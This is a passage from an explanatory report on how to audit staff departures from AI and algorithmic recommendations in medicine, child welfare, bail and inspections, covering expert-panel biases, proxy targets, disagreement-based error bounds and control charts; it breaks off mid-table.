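The two outpatient rates come from the same system in the same years. Cho and colleagues found the higher rate, using a different sampling method and their own step-by-step criteria. They accepted many overrides because the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly or was close to the cut-off.

The 87.5% rate of appropriate overrides, by contrast, was high largely because the advice was poor. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the newer software concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the older software had no active alerts. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, so doctors were right to dismiss them. A manager would be mistaken to read the high rate as a sign of better judgement among the doctors.

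### Whether bad overrides harm patients

The 87.5% comes from one of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. In that study, of six intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital, two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides and found 81.6% appropriate. Their criteria included whether the patient had received the drug before, how the patient's heart was beating before treatment, and whether the patient was receiving only comfort care.

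Two reviewers who did not know those verdicts then looked for harm. The patient received the drug in 1,636 cases, and the reviewers found an adverse drug event in 56 of them. The study reports 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, with the odds of harm about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

This is useful evidence that the experts' verdicts are related to actual harm, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Poly and colleagues list harm rates for each type of alert, and the two headline rates are plain averages of those, so a rare type of alert counts as much as a common one. The published 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 4.63 to 7.71, is also too narrow for a study with only 56 events. In 52 of the 56, the drug was only a possible cause, and intensive-care patients often become confused or develop abnormal heart rhythms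 for other reasons.

Smaller studies of intensive care at the same hospital are consistent with a link between mistaken overrides and harm, but they add little evidence. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (AHRQ PSNet, 2017) summarises one with only seven adverse events, which were more likely after mistaken overrides. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) reports no harm after 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that patients should not take together, but with so few cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 7%.

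### Reviewers who know how the case ended

A reviewer who knows that a patient bled will probably find the warning more convincing than it seemed at the time. Written criteria can make this hindsight bias worse. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* classed continuing a medicine that the patient took at home as inappropriate if the patient had a possible reaction to it during the hospital stay, so two doctors could make the same choice on the same facts and get opposite verdicts.

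A similar rule in the intensive-care study could have made its link between bad overrides and harm partly circular, but the effect was probably small because only one of the 56 adverse events involved a home medicine.

It would be better to show the reviewer the file only up to the moment of decision, have them record a verdict on the choice, and then open the rest so they can check what the doctor did next, such as whether she ordered the blood test she promised. Ending the file at the decision is the simplest remedy, but the reviewer couldn't check this follow-up.

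### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

Seeing a recommendation can also bias a reviewer towards it. An expert on the Kenyan panel who had just called the tool's advice safe and appropriate may have found it hard to approve of a refusal to follow it, even where either choice was reasonable.

An auditor can reduce this problem by giving reviewers the case without the recommendation or the final choice, asking what they would do, and comparing their answers with both. The auditor can also show reviewers the recommendation and the final choice as A and B, in random order, without saying which came from the software. Neither method works well for a warning, because the reviewer has to read the warning to judge whether the doctor should have heeded it.

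### Criteria from the same source as the advice

Incorporation bias occurs when the reference standard includes the thing being tested. The reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged the danger of each drug combination partly from the same two databases that the alerts used, Partners HealthCare's own and a commercial one, First DataBank. If a database wrongly listed a combination as dangerous, the software would produce a false warning and the reviewers would fault the doctor who ignored it.

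Such a review would also have missed the carvedilol fault described earlier, because a reviewer working from the same incomplete drug list would have marked the doctors wrong. Auditors can guard against this by having someone who didn't build the tool write the criteria from other evidence.

### Files that leave out what the decider saw

A doctor may know from conversation that a patient has taken two drugs together for years, but never write it down. Cho and colleagues sometimes had difficulty finding evidence in the chart for the reason a prescriber had given. If reviewers can choose only between "appropriate" and "inappropriate", they are likely to count missing documentation against the doctor.

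Reviewers therefore need a "cannot tell" option. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a study of a Seoul emergency department, included one and used it for 6 of 382 responses. An auditor could also interview the doctor soon after the decision, though the doctor may give a justification she thought of afterwards.

### Experts who disagree

The studies in Poly and colleagues' review report κ values between 0.79 and 0.97, which is excellent agreement. But detailed criteria can produce high agreement even if the criteria are wrong. Under a rule that any interaction with a risk of harm makes an override inappropriate, for example, two reviewers will rarely differ because they have little left to judge.

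*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* used roughly that rule, counting a risk no matter how rare the harm was. None of its 15 interaction overrides passed review. In the intensive-care study, which covered units at the same hospital during some of the same months, 82% of interaction overrides passed. The 15 overrides were unusual because the doctors had called every warning inaccurate, but the strict rule probably explains much of the difference.

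Reviewers can agree much less when a question leaves more room for judgement. Park and colleagues' reviewers had a κ of 0.47 on whether an alert suited the patient and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well. They settled their differences by discussion, so the final figure of 92.4% appropriate responses doesn't show how many cases they had disagreed on. An audit should publish that number beside the final rate.

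### The arithmetic of an imperfect panel

Suppose a panel errs 10% of the time in each direction. It rejects 10% of the departures that were really appropriate and approves 10% of those that were not. If the true share of appropriate departures is p, the panel will report

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A true rate of 60% then appears as 58%, a small difference, but a true rate of 95% appears as 86%, which makes an excellent department look only good. The gap between two departments with these rates shrinks from 35 points to 28.

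The effect on individuals is worse. Of 1,000 departures in the excellent department, 950 are appropriate, and the panel wrongly rejects 95 of them. It also correctly rejects 45 of the other 50. About two thirds of the decisions it rejects (95 of 140) are therefore appropriate, so a manager should not discipline anyone based on one verdict.

An auditor who knows the panel's error rates can correct the overall figure by reversing the formula, which gives p = (reported rate − 0.1) / 0.8. The error rates are hard to learn, and κ is a poor guide to them because it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reviewers' skill. Two reviewers who err independently 10% of the time would agree on 82% of cases in either department, but their κ would be about 0.63 where 60% of departures are appropriate and 0.25 where 95% are. Park and colleagues' κ of 0.28 may therefore be weaker evidence about their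 reviewers than it seems.

Errors that the panel shares with the AI distort the panel's results more than random errors do. Suppose staff depart from yes-or-no advice 200 times and are right in 120 of those cases. The three rows below give the true result and the verdicts of two panels that each make 20 mistakes.

| | Staff right | Tool right |
|---|---|---|
| True result | 120 | 80 |
| Panel with random errors | 116 | 84 |
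| Panel whose errors all favour the tool | 100 | 100 |

Random errors partly cancel out, so the staff still lead. On average, such errors shrink the lead without reversing it, as long as the panel is right more often than wrong. The 20 shared errors erase the lead, and 30 would make the tool appear better than the staff.

Adding reviewers helps against random errors, because reviewers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same case, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all learned from the same guideline. In that case, the reviewers would agree with each other and with the tool, and κ would be high.

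### What a review of departures alone leaves out

In most of these studies, the panel reviewed only overrides. An auditor can learn from such a review how many departures were right, but not how many wrong recommendations staff accepted.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 300 |
| Departures | 100 | 100 |
| Appropriate departures | 90 | 90 |
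| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 210 |

A panel that made no errors but saw only the departures would rate 90% of them appropriate at both hospitals. It would miss the 210 bad recommendations that staff at the second hospital followed.

In the intensive-care study, doctors overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and pharmacists approved 3 of the 21 overrides they reviewed. These results suggest the alerts were good, but nobody checked whether the accepted alerts suited the patients.

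Park and colleagues reviewed cases where doctors followed alerts as well as cases where they overrode them, and judged each alert separately from the doctor's response. Of the 23 inappropriate responses they found, 15 were overrides of sound alerts and 8 were cases where the doctor followed an unsuitable alert. A review of overrides alone would have missed those 8, about a third of the total. These proportions don't apply to the whole department, because the team chose alerts that doctors often overrode.

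Their review also found that the log overstated acceptance. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but in many of those cases the doctor had withdrawn the order and then issued the same prescription again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, which brought the number of overrides to 355. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were therefore departures.

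### A heart-scan comparison with no referee

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compares cardiologists with EchoGo Pro, a system that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress and rates the risk of severe coronary artery disease. The data cover 854 patients in a trial where the cardiologists received the system's report.

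| Cardiologist's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI rejected the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Where both gave a definite answer, they agreed in 512 of 625 cases, or 82%. Most of those were healthy-looking scans, so chance could explain much of the agreement, and κ is only about 0.30. The study does not establish who was right in any of the 113 cases where they disagreed.

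Mahdavi and colleagues point out that counting a patient as positive when either the cardiologist or the AI said so would raise the number of positives from 153 to 189. The 36 extra patients might have a disease that the cardiologists missed, or they might face needless tests because of the AI's false alarms. For the 77 patients whom only the cardiologist called positive, either the AI missed a disease or the cardiologist raised a false alarm.

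An adjudication panel would first have to decide which finding to judge. The cardiologists looked for parts of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress, while the AI estimated whether an artery was at least 70% blocked. A patient can have one without the other, so in some of the 113 cases both answers may be right. The panel would also need the patients' histories. The AI had only the images, and disagreement was more common in patients with diabetes or known coronary disease, though not after the analysis adjusted for other characteristics.

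Sending the panel only the 113 disagreements would again leave out possible errors. If 2% of the 474 patients whom both called negative had severe disease, the review would miss nine or ten of them. An auditor should also send the panel a random sample of those 474 cases and some of the 222 scans that the AI rejected.

### Whether expert labels are ground truth

AI developers often call expert labels "ground truth" and measure a tool's accuracy against them. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf question that habit in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021). They followed managers at a major US hospital who were evaluating five machine-learning tools. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in practice.

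Lebovitz and colleagues attribute this to a gap between experts' "know-what", the answer they write on a label, and their "know-how", how they deal with uncertainty in practice. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a scan may look up older images or ask the treating doctor. If she has to label the scan on its own, she gives a yes or no, and the developer treats it as fact. The same criticism applies to a panel that relies on a short file to judge departures.

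Unlike an audit by outcomes, expert review can judge a decision by what was knowable at the time. If two doctors override the same warning on the same facts and only one patient bleeds, an audit by outcomes will fault one doctor and clear the other, while a good panel will treat them alike. Even at the intensive-care study's high estimate of 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides, about five out of six did no detectable harm, and an audit by outcomes would have passed all of those.

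This is a good reason to use expert review, but it doesn't answer the objection from Lebovitz and colleagues. It shows that outcomes are a poor guide to single decisions, not that the experts are right. It also applies only to panels whose case files leave out the outcome. The term "ground truth" seems unjustified for most of the reviews described here, though a panel's verdicts deserve more weight if its members judged independently, they used criteria from outside the tool, and their verdicts turned out to predict harm.

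Panels could also capture more of the know-how if they could answer "get more information first". When Mahdavi and colleagues asked 61 cardiologists what they would do if an AI contradicted them, most described ordering more tests, seeking a second opinion or rechecking the patient's records. Few would simply accept either the AI's answer or their own. A panel with this option would sometimes find that the doctor's decision and the tool's recommendation were both premature.

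## Targets that no later fact can verify

An expert panel can judge an overridden drug warning because doctors broadly agree on what a prescription is for. Some decisions have no such agreed purpose. If a judge departs from a sentencing tool out of mercy, as in the earlier example, nothing the young man does afterwards will show whether he deserved it. A question like this, which no later observation can settle, is an unverifiable target. Auditors often confuse it with questions whose answers exist but are missing from the records.

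### Four kinds of missing answer

| Why the answer is missing | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| It has not happened yet | A bank grants a five-year loan against advice, and the borrower is in her first year | Yes, if the auditor waits |
| The choice hid it | A judge detains a defendant against advice to release him | Partly, if the auditor can see what similar people did after release |
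| The record holds only a proxy | A court wants to know about new crimes and has a record of arrests | Only if the new data come closer to crime itself; more arrest records won't help |
| There is no fact to find | A council must decide which family deserves the next flat | No |

Data can still inform a question of value. A council that learns how long disabled tenants wait may change its mind about who should come first. But two councillors could accept the same figures and still disagree. If the council writes a priority rule, an auditor can check departures against it to see whether staff followed the rule, but not whether the rule is fair.

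Choosing "the best candidate" for a job depends on both facts and values. Which applicant would sell the most phones is a factual question, even though the firm will never see how the rejected applicants would have sold. To choose the best candidate, the firm must also decide how much sales matter compared with honesty or patience with new colleagues, and sales records can't settle that.

A

 decision about a single report of child neglect can be hard to verify for four reasons. When a call worker in Allegheny County decides not to investigate, the county must wait two years to learn whether anyone reported the child again in that time. Nobody will learn what an investigator would have found. A new report is only a rough sign of harm. How much risk justifies sending an investigator into a family's home is also a value judgment.

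### "Departures did worse on the recorded outcome, so they were mistakes"

This inference is common in audits, and it is valid only if all of these premises hold:

1. The auditor can tell what would have happened if staff had followed the advice.
2. The decision did not change the recorded outcome in a way that makes a good choice look bad.
3. The recorded outcome is a good measure of what the decision was about.
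4. Staff had no other legitimate aim.

Random checks and comparisons between lenient and strict judges can support the premise about what would have happened, but not the other three premises.

Health-care cost can be a poor measure of illness. Many US health systems use software to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool that predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care reduces spending on their treatment. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

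Suppose a nurse has one place left on a care programme. The tool recommends a man with a predicted cost of $9,000 next year over a woman with a predicted cost of $4,000. The nurse knows that the woman has uncontrolled diabetes and rarely manages to see a doctor, so she gives the woman the place. A year later, the man has cost more, as the tool predicted. An audit based on cost would count the nurse's decision as an error, although she gave the place to the sicker patient.

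Allegheny's first tool used two models to predict whether a child would be reported again or placed in foster care within two years, as Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. These events are proxies too, because neither is the same as maltreatment. A neighbour with a grudge can report a safe child twice, and maltreatment may go on for years without a second report if few adults see the child.

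Foster care placement is also a flawed measure because an investigation can prevent it. For example, a worker might send an investigator despite a low score. The investigator finds that the father drinks heavily and arranges treatment, and the child stays safely at home. Because the county records no placement, an audit based on placement would count the investigation as needless. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* warns that call workers, too, could start to aim at this proxy. If they investigated mainly the families that the county was likely to separate, children whom other help could protect would be at greater risk, and families would have more reason to see the agency as an adversary.

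The premise that staff had no other aim fails when the tool's target leaves out something that matters to the decision (an "omitted payoff"). A bail judge may care about a defendant's freedom as well as the risk of a new arrest. A manager may hire the second-ranked applicant because nobody else on the team speaks Spanish.

People can also use omitted payoffs to excuse any departure, by claiming afterwards that they had another aim. An auditor can limit this by having staff record their aims before the outcome is known and by checking whether the law allows those aims. In the large city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges were legally required to consider only misconduct, so mercy would not have justified a departure. The aim should also be visible in the pattern of choices. If the manager says she departs from recommendations to find Spanish speakers, most of the people she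 hires against advice should speak Spanish.

### How a proxy and its target come apart

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for what people care about, such as a child's safety, and Y for the proxy in the records, such as a foster placement. Developers usually treat Y as if it were Y* and train a model to predict Y. They can test the model's predictions on records they held back from training, but they can't test the choice of proxy that way, because no record contains Y*.

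A tool that is highly accurate on the proxy may therefore be much less accurate on the target. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers that match the proxy in 95% of cases, and the proxy matches the target in 80%. The tool matches the target in 85% of cases if all its mismatches with the proxy occur where the proxy is wrong, and in 75% if none do.

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias in proxies. Measurement error, such as cost standing in for illness, can arise in any task. The other four arise where decisions affect outcomes:

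- The decision may change the outcome, as the home visit did.
- It may determine whose outcomes anyone sees, which is the selective labels problem.
- Past deciders may have chosen some groups more often than others, so that the records represent those groups unevenly.
- Facts missing from the records may have influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes.

Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on AI advice. In 66 of them, researchers assumed that the proxy was the target, that people and the tool had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. In one of the 72, for example, people guessed the number of jellybeans in a jar, which no decision can change. Under those three assumptions, rejecting accurate advice is an error. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that separated justified doubt about a tool with the wrong target from a dislike of algorithms.

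They also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which developers imagine a tool that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. The test is useful for audits too. If an auditor judges departures by the same proxy, every departure from such a tool's yes-or-no advice will count as a mistake, whatever the staff knew.

A partial remedy is to check departures against several proxies. A child-welfare agency may have records of confirmed abuse, hospital visits and families accepted for services, as well as new reports and placements. Departures that look bad on every measure are hard to defend, but if they look bad only on placement, staff may have been aiming at something else.

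### Seven checks on a measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a more systematic test from the social sciences. They call an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or teaching quality, a construct. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct, and they divide it into seven aspects. The table applies each aspect to health-care cost.

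| Aspect | A check on cost as a measure of health need |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the figures look plausible, with very ill patients generally costing more? |
| Content validity | Does cost cover everything that need includes, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a trusted measure, such as doctors' ratings of need? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it partly measure something else, such as access to care? |
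| Predictive validity | Do patients with equal costs have equally good health? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know about who is ill? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to patients when a hospital acts on it? |

Cost probably has face validity, which is why it seemed a reasonable choice. It fails on content validity because it also reflects access to care, and on predictive validity because Black and white patients with equal costs differed in health. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure can be valid enough for planning a budget but not for judging a nurse.

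Agreement with another measure is weak evidence if both have the same fault. Two risk scores that both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest. An auditor who checks departures against several proxies has to watch for shared faults. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models that act as judges, so it is relevant to any organisation that has a language model grade its departures.

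Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about measurement from disputes about what a word should mean. ProPublica's journalists called COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended equally often in both groups. When the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, a tool like this can't satisfy both standards. A judge's departures could therefore improve fairness by one definition and worsen it by the other, and the auditor would need someone to choose which definition to use.

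### When a flawed proxy is still worth following

None of this shows that people should ignore tools with flawed targets. Staff who decide without a tool also rely on rough signs, often without noticing, and nobody can examine their hunches the way Obermeyer and colleagues examined the cost score.

The field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025) supports this reply. Giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The paper suggests that the score may have prompted workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on stereotypes. If so, the score helped as a benchmark. But the disparities were measured in who was investigated, so the result can't show whether children were safer.

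To illustrate when the reply holds, suppose a tool predicts health costs perfectly and doctors examine 1,000 patients to find out who needs help.

| | Tool right about need | Staff right about need |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (800 patients) | 720 (90%) | 520 (65%) |
| Smaller group (200 patients) | 80 (40%) | 130 (65%) |
| All patients | 800 (80%) | 650 (65%) |

The tool beats the staff overall despite its flawed target. But the hospital would get even more right answers (850) if staff followed the tool for the larger group and used their own judgement for the smaller one. An audit that judged decisions by cost would mark every departure in the smaller group as an error.

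Following a flawed proxy therefore makes sense when it matches the target more often than real staff do in similar cases and the aims it omits are minor. To compare the two, someone has to measure the target at least once, as the doctors did here. When the target is a question of value, no such measurement is possible, and a claim that the tool "beats" human discretion has no clear meaning.

### Minimum error rates from disagreement

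When no later fact can show which answers were right, an auditor can still find a minimum error rate by giving the same files to two caseworkers. Suppose each file poses a yes-or-no question with one right answer, and the caseworkers disagree on 30 of 100 files. One of them must be wrong on each of those 30 files, so at least 30 of their 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 15%. Low disagreement doesn't imply a low error rate, because two caseworkers can agree on every file and be wrong on all of them.

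The same arithmetic applies when one person judges the same file twice. An auditor can give a caseworker disguised copies of her old cases several months later. If she reverses herself on 20 of 100, at least 10% of her 200 answers were wrong. For a question of value, a reversal need not be an error, since both answers may be defensible, but it still means that a family's treatment depended on when she saw the file.

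Jacobs and Wallach call this kind of stability test–retest reliability. Their example is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching could in principle have changed that much, but they consider it extremely unlikely. When the file is identical both times, an auditor can rule out a real change as the explanation.

### Learning from experts who agree

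Giving each file to several people is expensive, and most organisations record only one person's decision per case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* offers a way to estimate agreement from such records:

1. Train a model to predict what staff decided from the data in each case.
2. Pick out the cases where it predicts one choice with very high probability, for example 95%.
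3. Recalculate the prediction with slightly more weight on each person's past decisions in turn.
4. Keep the cases where no single person, or small group, drives the prediction.

The reweighting matters because one worker may handle nearly all the night calls. Her decisions on those calls could be perfectly predictable even if no other worker agreed with them.

The paper then trains a new tool on the staff's decisions where they appear consistent and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. In Allegheny's data, the paper finds cases that call workers consistently treated as high risk but a model trained on placements did not. The new tool identifies such cases more precisely.

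The method works only if consistent experts are closer to the truth than the recorded outcome, and the decision records can't show whether they are. Staff may agree because they share a prejudice. The method filters out a bias that only sometimes affects decisions, but it would learn a bias that led nearly everyone to make the same choice about a group. The paper suggests comparing decision rates between groups and treating a difference as a warning sign, not as proof.

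An auditor could apply the same idea to departures. If nearly every worker departs from the tool's advice on calls about one kind of family, the tool's target probably leaves something out, or the workers share a mistake. If only one worker does, her manager should ask her why. The auditor should estimate consistency from decisions that people made without the tool, because staff who all saw the same advice may agree for that reason alone.

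### Racial disparities in Allegheny screening

Auditors can also compare how staff treat different groups without knowing which decisions were right. Cheng and colleagues compared what Allegheny's call workers did with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, which the county has never allowed. They reported that workers reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20 percentage points to 9.

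The county then told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in their *Extended Analysis* of the paper.

| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

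The finding about disparity held after the data were corrected, but the finding about accuracy did not. On the original data, the tool alone matched its own target outcomes more often than workers did (51.0% against 46.5%). On the corrected data, workers did slightly better (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate. They also object to the comparison because the workers were not trying to predict those outcomes.

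A smaller gap doesn't prove that workers recognised unfair scores. If they had investigated 63% of the children with high scores and 23% of the rest, regardless of race, the rates would have been almost exactly those in the table, because a larger share of Black children had high scores. Departures unrelated to race narrow the gap by weakening the link between score and decision, and workers who decided by tossing a coin would have closed it completely. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no apparent racial difference in workers' willingness to follow the recommendation, which fits this explanation.

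The interviews are better evidence of deliberate correction. Workers told Cheng and colleagues that they assessed each report as a whole and adjusted for the tool's limits. But a smaller gap is an improvement only if the extra investigations of Black families were unnecessary, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a real difference in need could justify some disparity.

### Irrelevant facts and unsupported reasons

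An auditor can also change a detail that should not matter, such as the family's surname, and give each version of the file to randomly chosen workers. If workers depart from the AI's recommendation more often with one surname than with the other, something is wrong, whatever the right decision was.

People must first agree on which facts are irrelevant. A GroupLens blog post (2022) quotes an Allegheny worker who saw no connection between a parent's prison term ten years earlier and the family's present situation. The county's first tool used criminal history as a predictor. An auditor could conclude either that the worker ignored evidence or that the tool used a stale fact. Data could show whether old prison terms predict harm, but not whether it is fair to hold them against a parent.

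Checking stated reasons against the case file is simpler. If a worker writes that she departed from the recommendation because the mother had started treatment, the file should mention the treatment. *How to train a bad algorithmic caseworker* (2022) similarly compared caseworkers' notes with scores from the child-welfare tool they used, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, which more than 30 US states have adopted. It found significant discrepancies in how the two described family risk. Such a mismatch shows that one record is incomplete or wrong but not which one, while a match confirms only that the stated reason was true.

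### Auditors whose scores moved

People who check decisions can change their standards when they start using AI. Headway, a US network of mental-health providers, employs licensed therapists to audit the notes that clinicians write after a patient's first appointment. The auditors pass or fail each note on 13 items, such as whether it covers the patient's history of trauma. In August 2025, Headway began showing the auditors pass-or-fail recommendations, with explanations, from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.

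McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health*, compared 9,711 notes that ten auditors reviewed before the change with 2,677 they reviewed after it. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but the changes behind that average ranged from −35% to +35%. The largest shifts, in both directions, came where auditors agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time. They passed a larger share of notes on trauma history and a smaller share on whether the treatment plan followed the evidence.

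McLeod and colleagues can't tell whether the auditors became more accurate. Clinicians may mention trauma in several parts of a note, so the AI may have found passages that auditors used to miss. The auditors may also have deferred to an AI that was too generous. Nobody reviewed the notes independently. The auditors' own ratings were the usual standard for judging the AI, so greater agreement would have made the AI look better in either case.

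If the notes were equally good in both periods, an auditor whose pass rate moved by 35 percentage points must have rated at least 17.5% of notes wrongly in at least one period. But the study was not randomised, and the notes may have changed.

This is also easier to check than whether a criminal sentence was deserved. A careful reader can check whether a note mentions trauma, so Headway could have a separate panel read a sample of notes without seeing the AI's answers. Deciding whether a treatment plan is good enough takes more judgement, and panel members might reasonably disagree.

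### One hundred departures under three standards

The inspection office's 100 departures were 40 extra inspections and 60 skipped ones. Suppose three auditors judge them and get these invented results.

| Standard | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 12 of 40 (30%) | How often did an extra inspection find a violation? |
| Expert panel | 65 of 100 (65%) | How often did experienced inspectors find the choice reasonable, given what the file contained at the time? |
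| Reason check | 90 of 100 (90%) | How often did the file support the reason that staff gave? |

The 30% figure doesn't cover the 60 skipped buildings, because nobody inspected them. The other 28 extra inspections found no violation, but they weren't necessarily mistakes. A 30% chance of finding a blocked fire exit may well justify a visit, depending on how the city weighs an inspector's time against the danger of a fire.

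The panel could judge all 100 departures because it did not need to know what was in the buildings. It approved 65 of them, but only 12 of the 100 uncovered a violation, so at least 53 of the approved departures had no violation to confirm them.

For at least 25 departures, the file supported the inspector's reason but the panel still found it unpersuasive. For example, an inspector might have skipped a restaurant because the owner had replaced the wiring in March. The file confirms the new wiring, but the panel sees no connection between wiring and a blocked exit.

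The average of the three figures, about 62%, would not help with any of the three questions. A manager needs the 30% to know whether the extra inspections found anything, the 65% to review her staff's judgement, and the 90% to know whether she can trust what they write in the log. She could probably raise the 90% to 100%, without finding any more violations, by making staff copy their reasons from the file.

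## Auditing departures over time

An audit goes out of date when the supplier updates the tool, experienced staff leave or the city changes its fire code. An organisation that relies on a tool for years therefore has to repeat the audit in a way that lets it compare results between rounds.

The auditor should write down the question and the reference standard before anyone looks at the data. If the inspection office wants to know whether its staff skip dangerous buildings, an outside inspector might visit 20 buildings each month, chosen at random from those that staff skipped against advice. A departure counts as wrong if the visit finds a violation that the fire code classes as serious. Without a written plan, a manager who dislikes the office's 30% score on outcomes can switch to its 90% score on the reason check.

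### Sampling agreements as well as departures

Suppose the office now gets 500 yes-or-no recommendations a month, and staff depart from 50 of them. A panel that reviewed only those 50 would miss the wrong recommendations that staff accepted, but reviewing all 500 would cost too much. The office can instead send the panel all 50 departures and a random 50 of the 450 agreements, so that each agreement in the sample represents nine agreements.

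Suppose the panel finds that 35 of the departures were right and that 5 of the 50 accepted recommendations it sampled were wrong. Scaled up to all accepted recommendations, those 5 errors become about 45, so the tool made about 80 errors that month and staff caught 35 of them, or 44%.

One month of data is too little to rely on. With 50 agreements in the sample, the true share of errors caught could plausibly be from 26% to 70%. A year of results at the same rates would narrow that range to between 38% and 50%.

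### Cases with known answers

The panel can be wrong too, so the auditor can add cases whose answers she already knows. She might take a building where last year's inspection found a blocked exit, change the address, attach a recommendation to skip the building, and see whether the staff object. Airports test their screeners similarly, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

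Some planted cases should carry correct recommendations, or an inspector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The office also has to exclude planted cases from its statistics and make sure no one is sent to an invented address. It should tell staff that planted cases exist, but keep them rare enough that people don't become more suspicious than usual. Planting five wrong recommendations a month would give 60 a year. If staff caught 42 of those, the auditor could estimate that their true catch rate was between about 57% and 81%.

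That figure probably overstates the share of errors the staff catch, because the auditor can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already discovered, and those are likely to be easier to spot than the rest. A hospital also can't safely put invented patients on a live ward. It can use a training copy of the software, but doctors who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

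### Letting outcomes mature

Suppose a bank's loan officers sometimes lend against a model's advice, and the bank wants to know how many of those loans default within a year. By December, a loan made in January has had eleven months to default, while a loan made in November has had one. If officers started overriding the model more often in the autumn, the overridden loans will be newer on average than the others and will look safer.

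The auditor should compare loans at the same age, leaving out any less than a year old. The results will then describe decisions made at least a year ago, perhaps with a model the bank has since replaced. Panel reviews and planted cases produce results within weeks, so the auditor can use them in the meantime and check later whether the panel's verdicts matched the defaults.

### A control chart for 500 recommendations a month

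A control chart plots a figure over time between two limits, which mark how far chance alone would normally move it. The office gets 500 recommendations a month and its usual departure rate is 10%, so

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) ≈ 0.0134

or 1.34 percentage points. Limits at three standard errors are therefore 4 points either side of 10%. A month with between 30 and 70 departures (6% to 14%) is unremarkable, and anything outside that range calls for an explanation. If nothing changes, chance will cause a false alarm less than once in 30 years.

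Keeping false alarms this rare makes the chart slow to show small changes. If the true rate rose to 12%, each month would have only about an 8% chance of crossing the upper limit. A second chart of yearly totals would help, since 6,000 recommendations give limits of about 8.8% and 11.2%. It would almost certainly show the rise to 12%, but not until the end of the year.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent. If one inspector decides a fifth of the cases and changes her habits, 100 decisions change together and the limits are too narrow. The auditor can check this against past months, and should widen the limits if the rate already varied by much more than 1.3 points in quiet periods.

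A change in the mix of cases can push the departure rate over the limit even when staff behaviour stays the same. Suppose staff depart from 5% of recommendations on routine buildings and 30% on complex ones. In a month with 400 routine buildings and 100 complex ones, the auditor should expect 50 departures, a rate of 10%. If the next month has 300 and 200, she should expect 75, a rate of 15%, which is over the limit. Plotting the gap between the actual number of departures and the number expected from that month's mix is better.

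The chart should also mark each new version of the tool. If an office recalculates the usual rate after every update, a slow change over five updates would never cause a breach. Keeping the original line on the chart next to the new one avoids this.

When the rate does cross a limit, there are usually several possible reasons.

| Explanation | What the log would probably show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
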